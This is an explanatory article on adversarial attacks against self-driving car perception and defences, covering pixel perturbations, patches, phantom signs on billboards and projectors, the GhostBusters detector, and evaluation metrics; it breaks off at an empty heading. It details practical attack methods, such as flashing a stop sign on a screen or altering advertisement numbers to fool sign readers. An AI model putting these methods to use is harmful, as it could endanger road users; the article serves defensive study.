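# Defending self-driving perception against adversarial images, patches and hacked billboards

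## How a car's cameras can be misled, and what a defence has to do

Self-driving cars and driver-assistance systems use neural networks to find lanes, vehicles, people and traffic signs in camera images. An attacker can make such a network give a wrong output by changing what the camera sees or records. A sticker on a stop sign, a picture on a roadside screen, or slight changes to the image's pixel values can be enough. Such a change is called an adversarial perturbation. Proposed defences range from software that raises an alarm to mathematical proofs that no perturbation within stated limits can alter the output.

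Researchers have known for more than a decade that tiny changes to an image can fool a neural network. Work on cars came a little later. *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), a survey by Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022), traces it to a 2017 paper whose authors saw no need to worry about object detection in cars. Two papers in 2018 then showed physical attacks that worked. The survey lists 48 papers with new attacks and only 8 with new defences.

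### From the camera to the wheels

When a car approaches a stop sign, light from the scene passes through a camera lens onto an image sensor, a grid of light-sensitive elements behind a mosaic of colour filters. Many sensors read this grid out line by line. An image signal processor then fills in the missing colours, corrects tone, removes noise and may compress the result. In *SoK*, a survey of this camera pipeline, Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024) note that most security research ignores these steps and treats the camera as a single unit. The steps matter because each changes pixel values, which can weaken a perturbation or give an attacker another way to interfere with the system.

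The finished image goes to the perception networks. An object detector draws labelled boxes around cars, people and signs, so the stop sign should now have a box. A semantic segmentation network gives every pixel a class, such as road, person or building. A tracker links the boxes from one frame to the next to work out each object's speed and direction. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes a modular design in which a prediction module then estimates where other road users will be over the next several seconds, a planning module chooses a path, and a control layer turns the path into steering, throttle and braking.

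A detection error in one frame may not change how the car drives. The tracker may discard an object that appears only once, and data from other sensors, such as radar or lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance), may override the camera's. But later modules can also make an error worse. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of sensor attacks, describes a case where an attacker adds a false moving vehicle to the lidar data. The false vehicle is too far away to trigger the brakes directly, but the prediction module forecasts that it will cross the car's path, and the planner brakes hard to avoid the predicted collision.

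End-to-end systems replace this chain with one network, or several trained together, to turn sensor data into driving commands. NVIDIA showed in 2016 that a network could steer from camera images alone. Tesla moved to an end-to-end design with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software in 2024, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez. Its robotaxis use only cameras, while Waymo's combine cameras, lidar and radar. In 2022 Shen and colleagues wrote that end-to-end designs were only for demonstration, which is no longer true. Many current systems keep internal maps of the scene or lists of objects, as Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, but they are still end-to-end because their training serves the final driving plan.

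Many attack detectors, which decide whether someone has tampered with an image or object, need boxes or confidence scores from the perception network that an end-to-end system may not expose. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents an attack detector that uses only the camera images. The paper also measures how much camera attacks harm two end-to-end driving agents in the CARLA driving simulator. In these closed-loop tests, the agent's commands moved the car, so each error changed what the cameras recorded next. In the worst case, the driving score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by penalties for collisions and traffic violations, fell by 99%. The other sensors worked normally throughout, and attacks on only some of the frames were enough to cause catastrophic failures.

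### Why a small change can flip an output

Write an image as a long list of numbers x, one for each colour value of each pixel, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The attacker adds a change d:

x′ = x + d, with ‖d‖ ≤ ε

The attack succeeds if the network's output for x′ is wrong. The bound ε limits the size of the change d, which is commonly measured in one of three ways. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of d, and the L0 norm is the number of values changed. Tests often use an L∞ bound of 8/255, which lets each colour value move by at most 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, a change people rarely notice. An adversarial patch is instead restricted to a limited region, but the pixels inside that region can take any value.

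Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a simple early explanation of why tiny changes to an image can mislead a network. Suppose that part of a network computes the dot product w·x, a weighted sum of the input values. An attacker who adds a change d to the input changes the sum to w·x + w·d. If each value can change by at most ε, the attacker sets each entry of d to +ε or −ε, matching the sign of the corresponding weight, so that every term in w·d increases the sum. With n values and weights of average size m, the sum rises by εmn. For a million input values, an average weight size of 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the rise is about 314. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. If the weights are all of equal size, it typically shifts the sum by εm√n, or about 0.3. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that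 they behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen, because designers choose near-linear components that are easy to train.

Crafted changes to an image can mislead driving software far more than random noise does, but this depends on the task. In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) altered the pixels around the car ahead and measured the error in the distance estimated by OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. For cars within 20 metres, random noise caused an average error of 0.30 metres, while the strongest crafted change caused one of 34.45 metres. On stop signs, random noise did more harm. It cut an object detector's accuracy score to about 70%, while the same crafted method left it at 95%.

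*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) offers a newer, geometric explanation. It examines the set of all images that a network assigns to a given class with over 90% confidence. For small images made of 3,072 numbers, this set had roughly 3,060 dimensions, whereas natural photographs of the same class vary along only about 10 to 20. The set of "cat" images therefore fills nearly the whole space of possible images, so a picture of anything else lies close to some point that the network confidently labels a cat. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets were harder to fool, though this is a correlation, and even the most robust network was far from human perception. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) adds that adversarial perturbations get easier to construct as inputs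 get larger, which is a concern for high-resolution car cameras. It is still unclear whether the cause lies in the geometry of the data or in the design of the networks.

### Four kinds of attack on the input

Noise over the whole frame matches the formula above most closely. The attacker slightly changes many pixel values after the sensor has captured the image. *UniAda* (2026) describes a single perturbation of this type that disturbs both steering and speed across a whole sequence of frames. The attack is difficult because the attacker has to get into the car's software or the connection between camera and computer. Shen and colleagues excluded from their survey any study that assumed such access without justifying it.

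An attacker can use a patch without access to the car. The patch can be a sticker on a sign, a poster, a pattern on clothing or an image on a screen. It is usually visible, but people may mistake it for graffiti or advertising.

A phantom is a projected or displayed picture of an object that the car mistakes for the real object. Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, in *Phantom of the ADAS*, made a Tesla stop in the road by showing a stop sign on a digital billboard for 125 milliseconds. The network arguably read the image correctly, since it did contain a stop sign. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) distinguishes pixel noise, which exploits a weakness of the model, from phantoms, which exploit its intended function. Training a network to ignore small pixel changes should therefore do little against phantoms.

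The last kind of attack interferes with the camera itself. Sound waves can disturb the motion sensors of an image stabiliser and blur the picture. Electromagnetic signals can put coloured strips across it, and flickering light can draw stripes on a sensor that reads line by line. An attacker can also blind the camera with a strong beam, or stick a translucent film with coloured spots onto the lens.

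Anything an attacker places in the scene has to keep working while the car moves. A printed patch stays the same, but its size, angle and lighting in the image change with every frame, and printers do not reproduce every colour (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022, *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision*). *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found that both distance and stronger light weakened patches. In photographs of 30 types of patch, an object detector's average precision (a score that penalises both missed objects and false detections) recovered from 60% at close range to 85% at 9 metres. Attackers compensate by optimising a patch over many simulated views in advance.

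### What attackers know and want

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the perception network, including its internal weights, and can compute which pixel changes do the most harm. Two thirds of the attacks in Shen and colleagues' survey assumed this. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot see the network's internals. The attacker can send the system many test images and observe its outputs, but *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) dismisses this as too slow against a moving car. The attacker can instead build the perturbation on a substitute network and hope that it also works on the real one. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge of the network. Separately, an attacker may know about the defence. An adaptive attack targets the defence as well as the perception network, and only 3 of the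 8 defence papers in the survey had tested against one.

An attacker may want to hide a real object, invent one that is not there, change a label (such as one speed limit to another) or alter the steering. Hiding and inventing are not equally hard. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published sign-hiding attacks on four commercial car models. Of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car, 28 had no effect, although some attacks worked every time against particular functions. Hiding often failed partly because these cars, once they have detected a sign, keep it in memory until they have passed it.

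A hiding attack must therefore succeed at every moment when the car could detect the sign, while an attack that invents a sign needs to succeed only once. If there were 20 such moments and they were independent, which real frames are not, an attack that hides the sign 90% of the time would succeed overall with probability 0.9²⁰, or 12%. An attack that invents a sign only 10% of the time would succeed with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. Most studies report success rates for single images, which can badly overstate or understate how often an attack succeeds overall. Only about a quarter of the attack and defence evaluations that Shen and colleagues reviewed covered the behaviour of the whole vehicle.

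### What a defence can deliver

Some defences detect an attack and raise an alarm without changing the image, typically because the camera's output conflicts with another sensor, with earlier frames or with the rest of the scene. Two thirds of the defences in Shen and colleagues' survey were consistency checks of this sort. Other defences repair the image by blurring it, covering the suspicious region or having a generative model redraw it, and then run the perception network on the result. The repair can also remove real detail.

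A third approach is to make the network sturdier, most often through adversarial training, in which developers add attacked images to the training data. This lowers the success rate of attacks but does not detect the ones that succeed, and it can reduce accuracy on clean images. A certified defence comes with a proof that no perturbation within stated limits can change the output. The proof applies only within those limits, so a guarantee for small patches does not cover a phantom.

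None of these determines what the car should do next. A safe reaction, such as slowing down, relying on other sensors or stopping, has to be engineered separately. Sahu and colleagues suggest a safe halt after an alarm.

A defence has to do all of this on the car's own computer, fast enough to keep up with the cameras. At 20 frames per second, it has 50 milliseconds per frame. One defence in Shen and colleagues' survey could not keep up with its sensors, and the papers on several others gave no timing. One method is also unlikely to be enough. Houben, Abrecht and colleagues (2021), in *Inspect, Understand, Overcome*, a survey by German carmakers, suppliers and research institutes, found that most safety mechanisms address only one weakness of neural networks, and concluded that a safety case will usually have to combine several mechanisms.

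### How researchers score defences

The basic measures of an attack detector are its true positive rate, the share of attacked inputs it flags, and its false positive rate, the share of clean inputs it flags. A detector that flags 180 of 200 attacked frames and 100 of 10,000 clean ones has rates of 90% and 1%. At 20 frames per second, a 1% false positive rate means 720 false alarms in an hour of ordinary driving, if every flagged frame counts as an alarm.

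Most attack detectors compute a suspicion score and raise an alarm above some threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more clean frames. The AUC is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every threshold. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The AUC is also the probability that a random attacked input scores higher than a random clean one. If three attacked frames score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three clean frames score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the attacked frame scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Because the AUC averages over all thresholds, including ones with far too many false alarms for a car, a high AUC does not guarantee a usable detector.

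Segmentation has its own score, mean intersection over union (mIoU). The score for each class is the number of pixels that both the network and the true labelling assign to it, divided by the number that at least one of them assigns to it. The mIoU is the average of these scores. For example, suppose an image has 80 pixels of road and 20 of a person, and the network labels all the road correctly but also labels half of the person as road. Road scores 80/90, or 0.89, and the person scores 10/20, or 0.50, so the mIoU is 0.69, even though 90% of the pixels are correct. Because every class has equal weight, an attack that erases a small pedestrian from the output lowers the mIoU far more than it lowers the share of correct pixels.

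## Recognising hacked billboards and projected images

Billboards are large, face oncoming traffic and show pictures that change often. An attacker can mislead passing cars without touching them by renting a billboard or breaking into the computer that runs a digital one. In some experiments, the billboard shows an abstract pattern computed to disturb a driving network. In others, it shows an ordinary picture of a stop sign or a person, called a phantom. An attack detector that checks objects can examine a phantom as it would any other detected object. But it can miss a pattern that only shifts the steering, because such a pattern may not produce a false object.

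### Boards and screens that change how a car drives

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018), in *DeepBillboard*, printed patterns for a 6-by-4-foot board beside a straight campus road. They drove past at 20 mph, filmed the approach from about 100 feet away, and ran the recorded frames through a steering network based on NVIDIA's design. In 268 of 900 frames, the board changed the steering angle by more than 19.8 degrees. They derived that limit from how far a car would drift:

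drift = speed × time × sin(steering error)

At 20 mph, or 8.9 metres per second, an error of 19.8 degrees that lasts a third of a second takes the car one metre off course.

The effect varied widely across the six test runs, which combined two patterns, one pushing the steering left and one right, with sunny, cloudy and dusk conditions. At dusk the left-pushing pattern exceeded the limit in every frame, with an average error of 26 degrees. If the runs were about equally long, that run accounts for more than half of the 268 frames. In two other runs no frame exceeded the limit. The test was not closed-loop, because the team had no self-driving car and a person drove throughout. The recordings therefore cannot show whether a self-driving car would have left its lane or recovered.

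Zhou and colleagues also inserted patterns digitally into existing driving footage and compared four steering networks. The least affected network was trained on images cropped to the road surface and with dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's units during training. They attribute its resistance to both measures. Cropping is a simple way to reduce a roadside board's effect, but it suits only a network that does nothing except follow the lane, because one that must also read signs and detect pedestrians needs to see the roadside.

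*Adaptive Adversarial Videos on Roadside Billboards* (Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2019) describes a closed-loop test in the CARLA simulator. A camera on the simulated billboard estimated the position of the approaching car, and the billboard changed its picture accordingly. A car driving straight ahead swerved onto the wrong side of the road, and in a version with heavy rain and traffic it hit another car and a two-wheeler. The swerve required a changing video, but a single still image made a car that was turning right carry straight on towards the billboard. The attacker had full access to the driving network, which worked from small images of 200 by 88 pixels. The paper reports sample cases without a success rate and leaves detection to future work.

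Segmentation networks have been harder to fool with patches. Nesti and colleagues used CARLA to design billboard patches for particular scenes, according to Wang and colleagues' survey of physical attacks. They tested in both simulation and the real world. According to another survey, *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022), the patches lowered accuracy but did not easily corrupt the segmentation, whereas patches against classifiers and object detectors usually work well. This resistance helps a car only if its driving decisions depend on the segmentation, since a board that fails against one network may still mislead another that processes the same image.

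Attackers can also mount screens on vehicles. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) describes a test in which screens on the side and rear of a car hid it from the object detector YOLOv2 in about 90% of video frames. In *Dynamic Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chahe, Wang and colleagues (2023) mounted a screen on a small robot car. The pattern on the screen caused a second robot car to read a real pedestrian sign elsewhere in the scene as a stop sign. They designed the pattern so that the false label stayed in the position of the real sign, where lidar would confirm an object. A defence that distrusts only signs shown on a screen would miss this attack, because the misread sign is not on the screen.

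Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Crash*, used a display on the back of a lead vehicle to divert the car behind it to a destination the attacker chose. The attack succeeded on 34 of 39 routes in the CARLA simulator, and the team also tried it on a small physical car. They designed it so that the diverted car would keep driving smoothly and obey traffic rules. An alarm that responds to erratic driving would therefore probably not go off, and a passenger who did not know the city might not notice anything wrong.

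### Phantom signs and real cars

An attacker needs no knowledge of the network to use phantoms. Researchers at Ben-Gurion University tested them on cars and devices that people can buy. On a closed road, they projected a picture of a pedestrian in front of a Tesla Model X driving at 18 mph under cruise control, and the car braked to 14 mph.

They then measured how long a phantom has to last for the Tesla to detect it. They made 24 videos for a 24-frame-per-second projector. In the first video, a stop sign appeared for one frame, or 41 milliseconds, in every second. In the next it appeared for two frames, and so on up to a full second. The Tesla faced a white screen 2 metres away. It detected every stop sign that lasted longer than 416 milliseconds, which is ten frames. The videos with longer phantoms contained fewer of them, from 14 appearances at eleven frames to one at 24 frames. If the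 team played each video once, this result is based on 105 appearances at very close range.

Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues then tested a billboard attack, described in *Demo*, a short paper from 2021. They took a McDonald's advertisement from YouTube and inserted a stop sign into the upper left corner of nine consecutive frames, for a total of 500 milliseconds. They did not want to hack a real billboard, so they stood a 42-inch television in the middle of a campus road and powered it from another car. Tesla's Autopilot, which they had switched on at the start of the road, stopped the car in the middle of the road.

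Sources differ on how long the image appeared in the Tesla billboard test. The project page by Nassi and colleagues gives 125 milliseconds, but their paper on the experiment gives 500. The shorter figure probably belongs to a different device. Vumetric's *Split-Second Phantom Images Fool Autopilots* (2020), a news summary, reports 420 milliseconds for the Tesla and 125 for a Mobileye unit, a camera system that warns the driver but does not control the car. Nassi and colleagues also used a billboard advertisement to make the Mobileye 630 issue false notifications.

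The Model X had radar and ultrasonic sensors, but neither could have detected the phantom because no solid object was there. Nassi and colleagues suspect that the car follows a "better safe than sorry" policy, braking for anything the camera detects even if the other sensors don't detect it. They informed both companies of their findings.

A phantom sign may continue to affect a car after the sign disappears. Wang and colleagues explain in their study of commercial sign recognition that ordinary object tracking usually drops a detection within 3 seconds, but some commercial cars store a sign until they have passed it. If a car stores a phantom in the same way, a sign displayed for half a second could affect the car for the rest of its approach.

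Printed advertisements can also cause false sign readings. In *bAdvertisement* (2022), Nassi, Shams and colleagues attached a printed lottery advertisement to the back of a car, to imitate an advertisement on a bus, and followed it in a Renault with a Mobileye 630 PRO. The advertisement showed the winning numbers in circles that resembled speed-limit signs. The team had changed one number from 35 to 30 because the device does not recognise 35 km/h signs, and the device reported a limit of 30. It also reported a limit of 50, a number that was in the original advertisement, so that error required no attack.

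Earlier tests by the same team explain why this worked. The team projected signs in the wrong colours onto a screen, and the device accepted all of them. It also accepted signs projected onto the leaves of a tree. The team concluded that the device classifies a sign by its shape and ignores its colour and surroundings. A person uses colour and surroundings to dismiss a picture of a sign, so a defence can try to use them too.

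### How GhostBusters checks a sign

Nassi and colleagues proposed a phantom detector called GhostBusters, which needs only the camera. It leaves the car's object detector unchanged and checks each sign that the detector finds. A patent application for the method, *Methods for Detecting Phantom Projection Attacks against Computer Vision Algorithms* (2023), gives the details:

1. The object detector draws a box around a sign in the camera frame.
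2. The context network receives the area around the sign, about a ninth of the frame, with the sign itself blanked out. It estimates whether a sign belongs in that place, for example on a post and not in the sky.
3. The surface network receives a tight colour crop of the sign. Bricks or leaves showing through suggest a projection.
4. The light network receives the same crop as a brightness map, in which each pixel keeps only the largest of its red, green and blue values. A projected sign emits light in a different way from paint that reflects it.
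5. The depth network receives a map of optical flow, the movement of each point between two consecutive frames. If a point moves by u pixels across and v pixels down, the map shows the direction of movement as a colour and the distance √(u² + v²) as brightness. Nearby objects move faster through the image than distant ones, so the map contains information about depth.
6. A fifth network, the combiner, decides whether the sign is real.

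The combiner takes the output of an inner layer from each of the four networks, which carries more information than a yes-or-no vote. In the patent application's example, this layer holds four numbers, so the combiner works from sixteen. The researchers preferred four specialised networks to a single large one because a single network might learn to rely almost entirely on brightness, the most obvious difference, and would then be easy to fool.

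The researchers collected images of real signs by driving around a city at night with a dashboard camera, and images of phantoms by driving past 40 types of sign projected onto nine surfaces. This gave 20,432 images for training and 5,108 for testing. The test images included a few surfaces absent from the training data. The context network had its own training set of 20,658 road images with the centre blanked out, some of which had contained a sign there.

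GhostBusters detected 99.4% of the phantoms in the test and flagged none of the real signs. It took an average of 1.2 milliseconds per sign, which is easily fast enough for a car, but the team measured this in batches of 500 signs on a desktop graphics card. Processing a single sign on a car's computer could take longer.

The researchers set the alarm threshold using the test images themselves, at a level where no real sign triggered it, so the false-alarm rate of zero does not predict the rate on new roads. Even with a threshold fixed beforehand, a test with no false alarms among n independent images is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence. If all 5,108 test images had shown real signs, that would be 0.06%. A car that checks 20 frames per second and has a sign in view a tenth of the time makes 7,200 checks an hour, so at 0.06% it would reject a real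 sign about four times an hour. Combining several frames of the same sign could reduce this. False alarms matter because the car might respond to one by ignoring a real stop sign.

The team also measured how much GhostBusters would help seven existing sign detectors. Without it, phantoms fooled the detectors in 81.2% to 99.7% of cases. The researchers say in one place that GhostBusters reduces this rate to 0.01%, and in another that it reduces it to under 1% on average. The second figure fits the rest of their results. If GhostBusters misses 0.6% of phantoms and the sign detectors accept 81.2% to 99.7% of those, between 0.5% and 0.6% get through. A rate of 0.01% would require GhostBusters to catch about 99.99% of phantoms, which might be possible at a looser threshold that also rejects some real signs.

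The patent application lists the results for different combinations of the networks, again with the threshold at zero false alarms:

| Networks in use | Phantoms detected |
| --- | --- |
| Context | 4.9% |
| Depth | 15.0% |
| Surface | 79.6% |
| Surface and light | 0% |
| Context and surface | 98.6% |
| Light and depth | 98.5% |
| Surface and depth | 99.0% |
| Context, surface and light | 66.7% |
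| Context, light and depth | 98.7% |
| Context, surface and depth | 98.7% |
| Surface, light and depth | 99.3% |
| All four | 99.4% |
| One ordinary network for the whole task | 90.6% |

Surface is by far the best single cue, but no network comes close to 99% alone. Surface detects 79.6% of phantoms by itself but none when combined with light, probably because the threshold has to be higher than the score of the most suspicious real sign in the test. One real sign with an extreme score can raise the threshold above almost every phantom's score. Small differences in the table therefore mean little, including the tenth of a percentage point that context adds to the other three. The comparison with an ordinary network is also uncertain, because the researchers elsewhere report its result as 97.6%.

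The researchers also tested GhostBusters against eight white-box attacks that altered the phantom to defeat the detector too. The combined system was on average over 50 percentage points more accurate than the individual networks. An attacker who controls only a projector also faces two problems that a billboard avoids, because car headlights wash out the projected image and a rough wall distorts it.

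### Screens instead of projections

The phantoms in the GhostBusters data were all projections, and the real signs all came from night drives. That suited a projector attack, which works best at night because daylight washes out a weak beam. But a digital billboard is bright enough to read in daylight, and GhostBusters had no daytime training images of real signs or phantoms. The 99.4% result is therefore weak evidence about billboards, and each of the four cues has to be reconsidered separately.

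Of the four cues, surface loses the most usefulness on a screen, because a screen is smooth and no bricks or leaves show through the sign. At close range the camera might record the grid of lights that makes up the picture, but the network was not trained to detect it. The table shows that the other three cues still detected 98.7% of phantoms without surface. However, that result also comes from projections, whose brightness and motion may have differed from those of an image on a screen.

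Emitted light could help a network distinguish a screen from a painted sign, but the difference may be small at night, when operators dim digital billboards and the reflective coating on traffic signs makes them very bright in headlights. Many real speed-limit signs on motorways are also electronic displays, so a network that rejects every sign that emits light would reject those too.

GhostBusters gained little from context, which ought to be the strongest cue because a stop sign in the corner of a hamburger advertisement is plainly out of place. The context network was trained on pictures of roads with and without signs, and nothing suggests that many of them included billboards. An attacker also controls the picture around the phantom. A car advertisement could show a street with a stop sign on a post, and when the vehicle is close to a large billboard, the network's input might show only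 that street.

Depth can help distinguish a real traffic sign from a picture of one on a billboard, but because a real sign is also flat, the useful comparison is between the motion of the sign and that of the background just beyond its edge. When a car drives forward at V metres per second, a point Z metres away that appears x pixels from the point the car is heading for moves outward in the image by about xV/Z pixels per second. If x is 200 and the car is travelling at 15 metres per second with a camera recording 20 frames per second, a real sign 20 metres away moves 7.5 pixels per frame, while trees 60 metres away move 2.5. If the sign and trees are both part of a picture on a billboard 20 metres away, they both move 7.5 pixels per frame.

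The depth network receives both the sign and the area around it, so in principle it can learn this difference. It would fail for a real sign on a wall, because the sign moves with the wall. A car waiting at a junction gets no depth from motion, and at long range the movements are too small to compare. An attacker could also animate the background of an advertisement to shift like real trees, although the illusion would work only for a car at a particular position and speed.

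Phantom people and vehicles should be easier to detect than phantom signs. A real pedestrian has limbs at different distances and a real car has a front and a side, so their parts move differently in the image as the camera approaches, whereas on a screen all the parts lie in one plane. GhostBusters was trained only on signs, and the patent application gives no test results for extending it to pedestrians, vehicles and traffic lights.

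GhostBusters cannot detect two groups of attacks, whichever cue it uses. The first group gives it no detected sign to crop. For example, a pattern on a billboard can shift the steering without producing a sign. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* describes another case, in which a projector put false lane lines on the track of a small test car and its steering deviated sharply. Lane lines have no bounding box and no expected position on a post for GhostBusters to check. The second group causes a real sign to be mislabelled. In the attack by Chahe and colleagues, GhostBusters would examine a real sign with an ordinary surface, light and position, and would presumably pass it despite the wrong label.

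Among the papers that cite Nassi and colleagues are two from 2024 that propose further phantom detectors, *PhaDe* and *DeGhost*.

### Other signs of a display

The patent application names three cues that GhostBusters does not use. Blur helps only against projectors, which cannot keep all of an uneven surface in focus. The angle of the sign can reveal a picture on a surface that does not face the road. Size looks more promising for screens. If a sign is w pixels wide and Z metres away, and the camera's focal length is f pixels, its true width is wZ/f. The 42-inch television that stopped the Tesla was only about 52 centimetres high, so the stop sign in its corner must have been smaller than an ordinary one, and a size check would probably have rejected it.

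The check requires measuring distance independently of the sign's apparent size, using two cameras, motion or another sensor. A system that estimates distance from apparent size would place a small sign further away and detect nothing wrong. The check can also miss a fake sign on a full-sized billboard, which has room for a sign of the correct size.

Timing can also help a car recognise a fake sign. A driver usually sees a real sign grow from a speck over several seconds, whereas the phantom in the advertisement appeared at full size and vanished half a second later. A car that waited for a sign to persist for one second before responding would have ignored it. At 50 km/h, the car travels 7 metres in the additional half second. That delay is acceptable for a stop sign first visible from far away, but not for a child who steps out from behind a van, so the car cannot apply it to people. The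 attacker can respond by showing the sign for longer. A driver is then more likely to notice it, but a robotaxi may have nobody looking at the road.

Three optical effects could also distinguish a display from a painted sign:

- **Flicker.** LEDs often switch on and off too fast for people to see, but a sensor that reads line by line records the flicker as stripes. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign*, exploit this effect to attack sign recognition, and a defence could look for the same stripes on a billboard. But traffic lights and electronic road signs use LEDs too, and many car cameras suppress flicker deliberately so that a traffic light never appears to be off.
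- **Polarisation.** The light from an LCD screen vibrates in one direction, so a camera with polarising filters could recognise the television in the Tesla test. Large outdoor billboards mostly use bare LEDs, whose light has no such preferred direction.
- **Moiré.** When the grid of lights in a display and the grid of pixels in a camera have similar spacing, they produce false bands in the image. For lights 10 millimetres apart and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the two spacings match at 10 metres. Much further away the lens blurs the lights together, and by 10 metres the car may already have reacted.

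These are arguments from physics, and none of the Tesla, Mobileye or GhostBusters experiments measured any of the three effects. Each would need road tests with real billboards in sun, rain and darkness before a carmaker could rely on it. None of them would help against a printed advertisement.

A more direct approach is to detect billboards and ignore what they show, without judging whether a sign looks genuine. A segmentation network or object detector could learn billboards as a separate class, outline each one, and discard any sign or person whose bounding box lies entirely inside the outline. This would work on printed billboards as well as screens. It would also have removed the stop sign in the Tesla test if the network had recognised a television in the road as a billboard.

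Real objects often stand in front of billboards. A pedestrian at a bus stop or a stop sign at a junction may appear entirely inside the outline of the poster behind. A car that discarded these objects would be worse off than one with no defence. The depth cue can distinguish them from pictures on the poster, because as the car moves, a person standing in front of the poster moves through the image faster than the poster does. Until the two movements differ clearly, it is safer to discard signs and keep people. Electronic speed-limit signs need an exception, which an attacker would then try to exploit by making a billboard resemble one.

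Discarding boxes does not stop the patterns of Zhou and colleagues or Patel and colleagues, which alter the steering directly. To block these patterns, the car would have to cover the whole billboard before the driving network receives the image. An end-to-end network would also need training on images with covered regions, so that the blank area did not disturb the steering. Moving screens are harder to handle, because a car that covers the display on the vehicle ahead must still track the vehicle.

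### Harmless pictures

Phantoms can occur without an attacker. Nassi and colleagues cite a Tesla that mistook a Burger King sign for a stop sign and slowed to a halt, and another that mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light. They also show object detectors labelling people in billboard and bus advertisements as pedestrians. This mistake could make a car brake needlessly for a billboard beside a clear road, though they point out that it may not matter on a bus, because a car should slow down for the bus anyway.

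*Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (2025) measured how often plain pictures cause this kind of error. The researchers inserted posters into recorded driving scenes and counted how often a camera-based 3D object detector reported an object within 2 metres of the poster. The rate was 1.5% without a poster, 8.0% with a poster of random content, 30.4% with an ordinary photograph of a vehicle, and 62.6% with a poster optimised for the attack. An ordinary photograph therefore produced much of the effect, though its rate fell to 6.3% when the false object had to lie within half a metre of the poster. The rates on a real road could differ because the posters were inserted digitally.

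Everyday advertisements give carmakers a practical reason to recognise displays even if nobody ever attacks one. They also provide test material, since any fleet that records its drives will have filmed thousands of pictures of people, cars and signs. Because advertisements vastly outnumber attacks, they will account for most of the phantoms a detector finds. The car should therefore ignore a detected phantom without taking it as evidence of an attack.

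### Securing the billboard

Nassi and colleagues cite a 2019 news report about a real attack in which men hacked an electronic billboard and played pornography on it. Unlike those men, someone who adds a stop sign for half a second wants people not to notice. The operator might never learn of it, because the phantom leaves no physical trace at the scene.

Billboard operators can make hacking harder with ordinary computer security, such as keeping the computer that plays the advertisements off the public internet and having it accept only files with a valid digital signature. They could also aim a small camera at the board to check that it shows the approved file. Before an advertisement goes live, they could run several object detectors on every frame and reject the advertisement if the detectors find a traffic sign. A 15-second video at 30 frames per second has only 450 frames, so this would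 take little computing time. The check would catch accidental phantoms as well as deliberate ones, but the detectors might find nothing unusual in a pattern designed for a particular driving network.

Rules about billboard content could also help. Some road authorities already require each image on a digital billboard to stay still for several seconds, to limit distraction. Such a rule would prevent a phantom from appearing too briefly for people to notice, but only if the display hardware enforced it, because an intruder who controlled the software would otherwise ignore it.

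Nassi and colleagues argue that a printing house is an easier target than a digital billboard, because billboard owners have already had warnings. An intruder can alter the file before printing without going near the road. The printing house could compare the finished poster with the customer's original, which would have exposed the change from 35 to 30 but not the 50, because the customer had put it there.

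None of this stops an attacker who owns or rents the display, or one who uses a projector, which doesn't need a billboard. Zhou and colleagues note that anyone can rent a billboard and that few rules govern its appearance. In the attacks that used screens on vehicles, the attackers owned the screens.

Nassi and colleagues suggest giving each traffic sign a QR code that records the sign's content and location, so that a car can ignore any sign without a valid code. A copied code would contain the wrong location, which the car would detect unless the attacker also falsified the car's satellite position. The scheme works only once every sign in a region has a code, because until then the car would drive past real stop signs that lack one. The codes would also not help the car detect phantom people and vehicles, which have no official version to compare them with.

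## Finding and masking adversarial patches

GhostBusters misses patterns that shift the steering without producing a false sign. Other defences search the whole image for the pattern itself. Most patches cover a small part of the image but have to outweigh everything else in it, even as the car's distance and angle change, which tends to make them easier to detect. They may cause unusually high values inside the network, dominate its decision, contain pixel values that are hard to predict, or have more contrast than natural surfaces do.

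Once a defence has found a patch, it can blank, blur or repaint that region. Some defences instead cover many possible positions in turn, which makes it possible to prove robustness to small patches. The main difficulty is that leaves, gravel, shop signs and patterned clothes share some of the features used to detect patches. A defence must therefore flag enough to catch patches without erasing parts of the scene that the car needs.

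### How Z-Mask finds a patch

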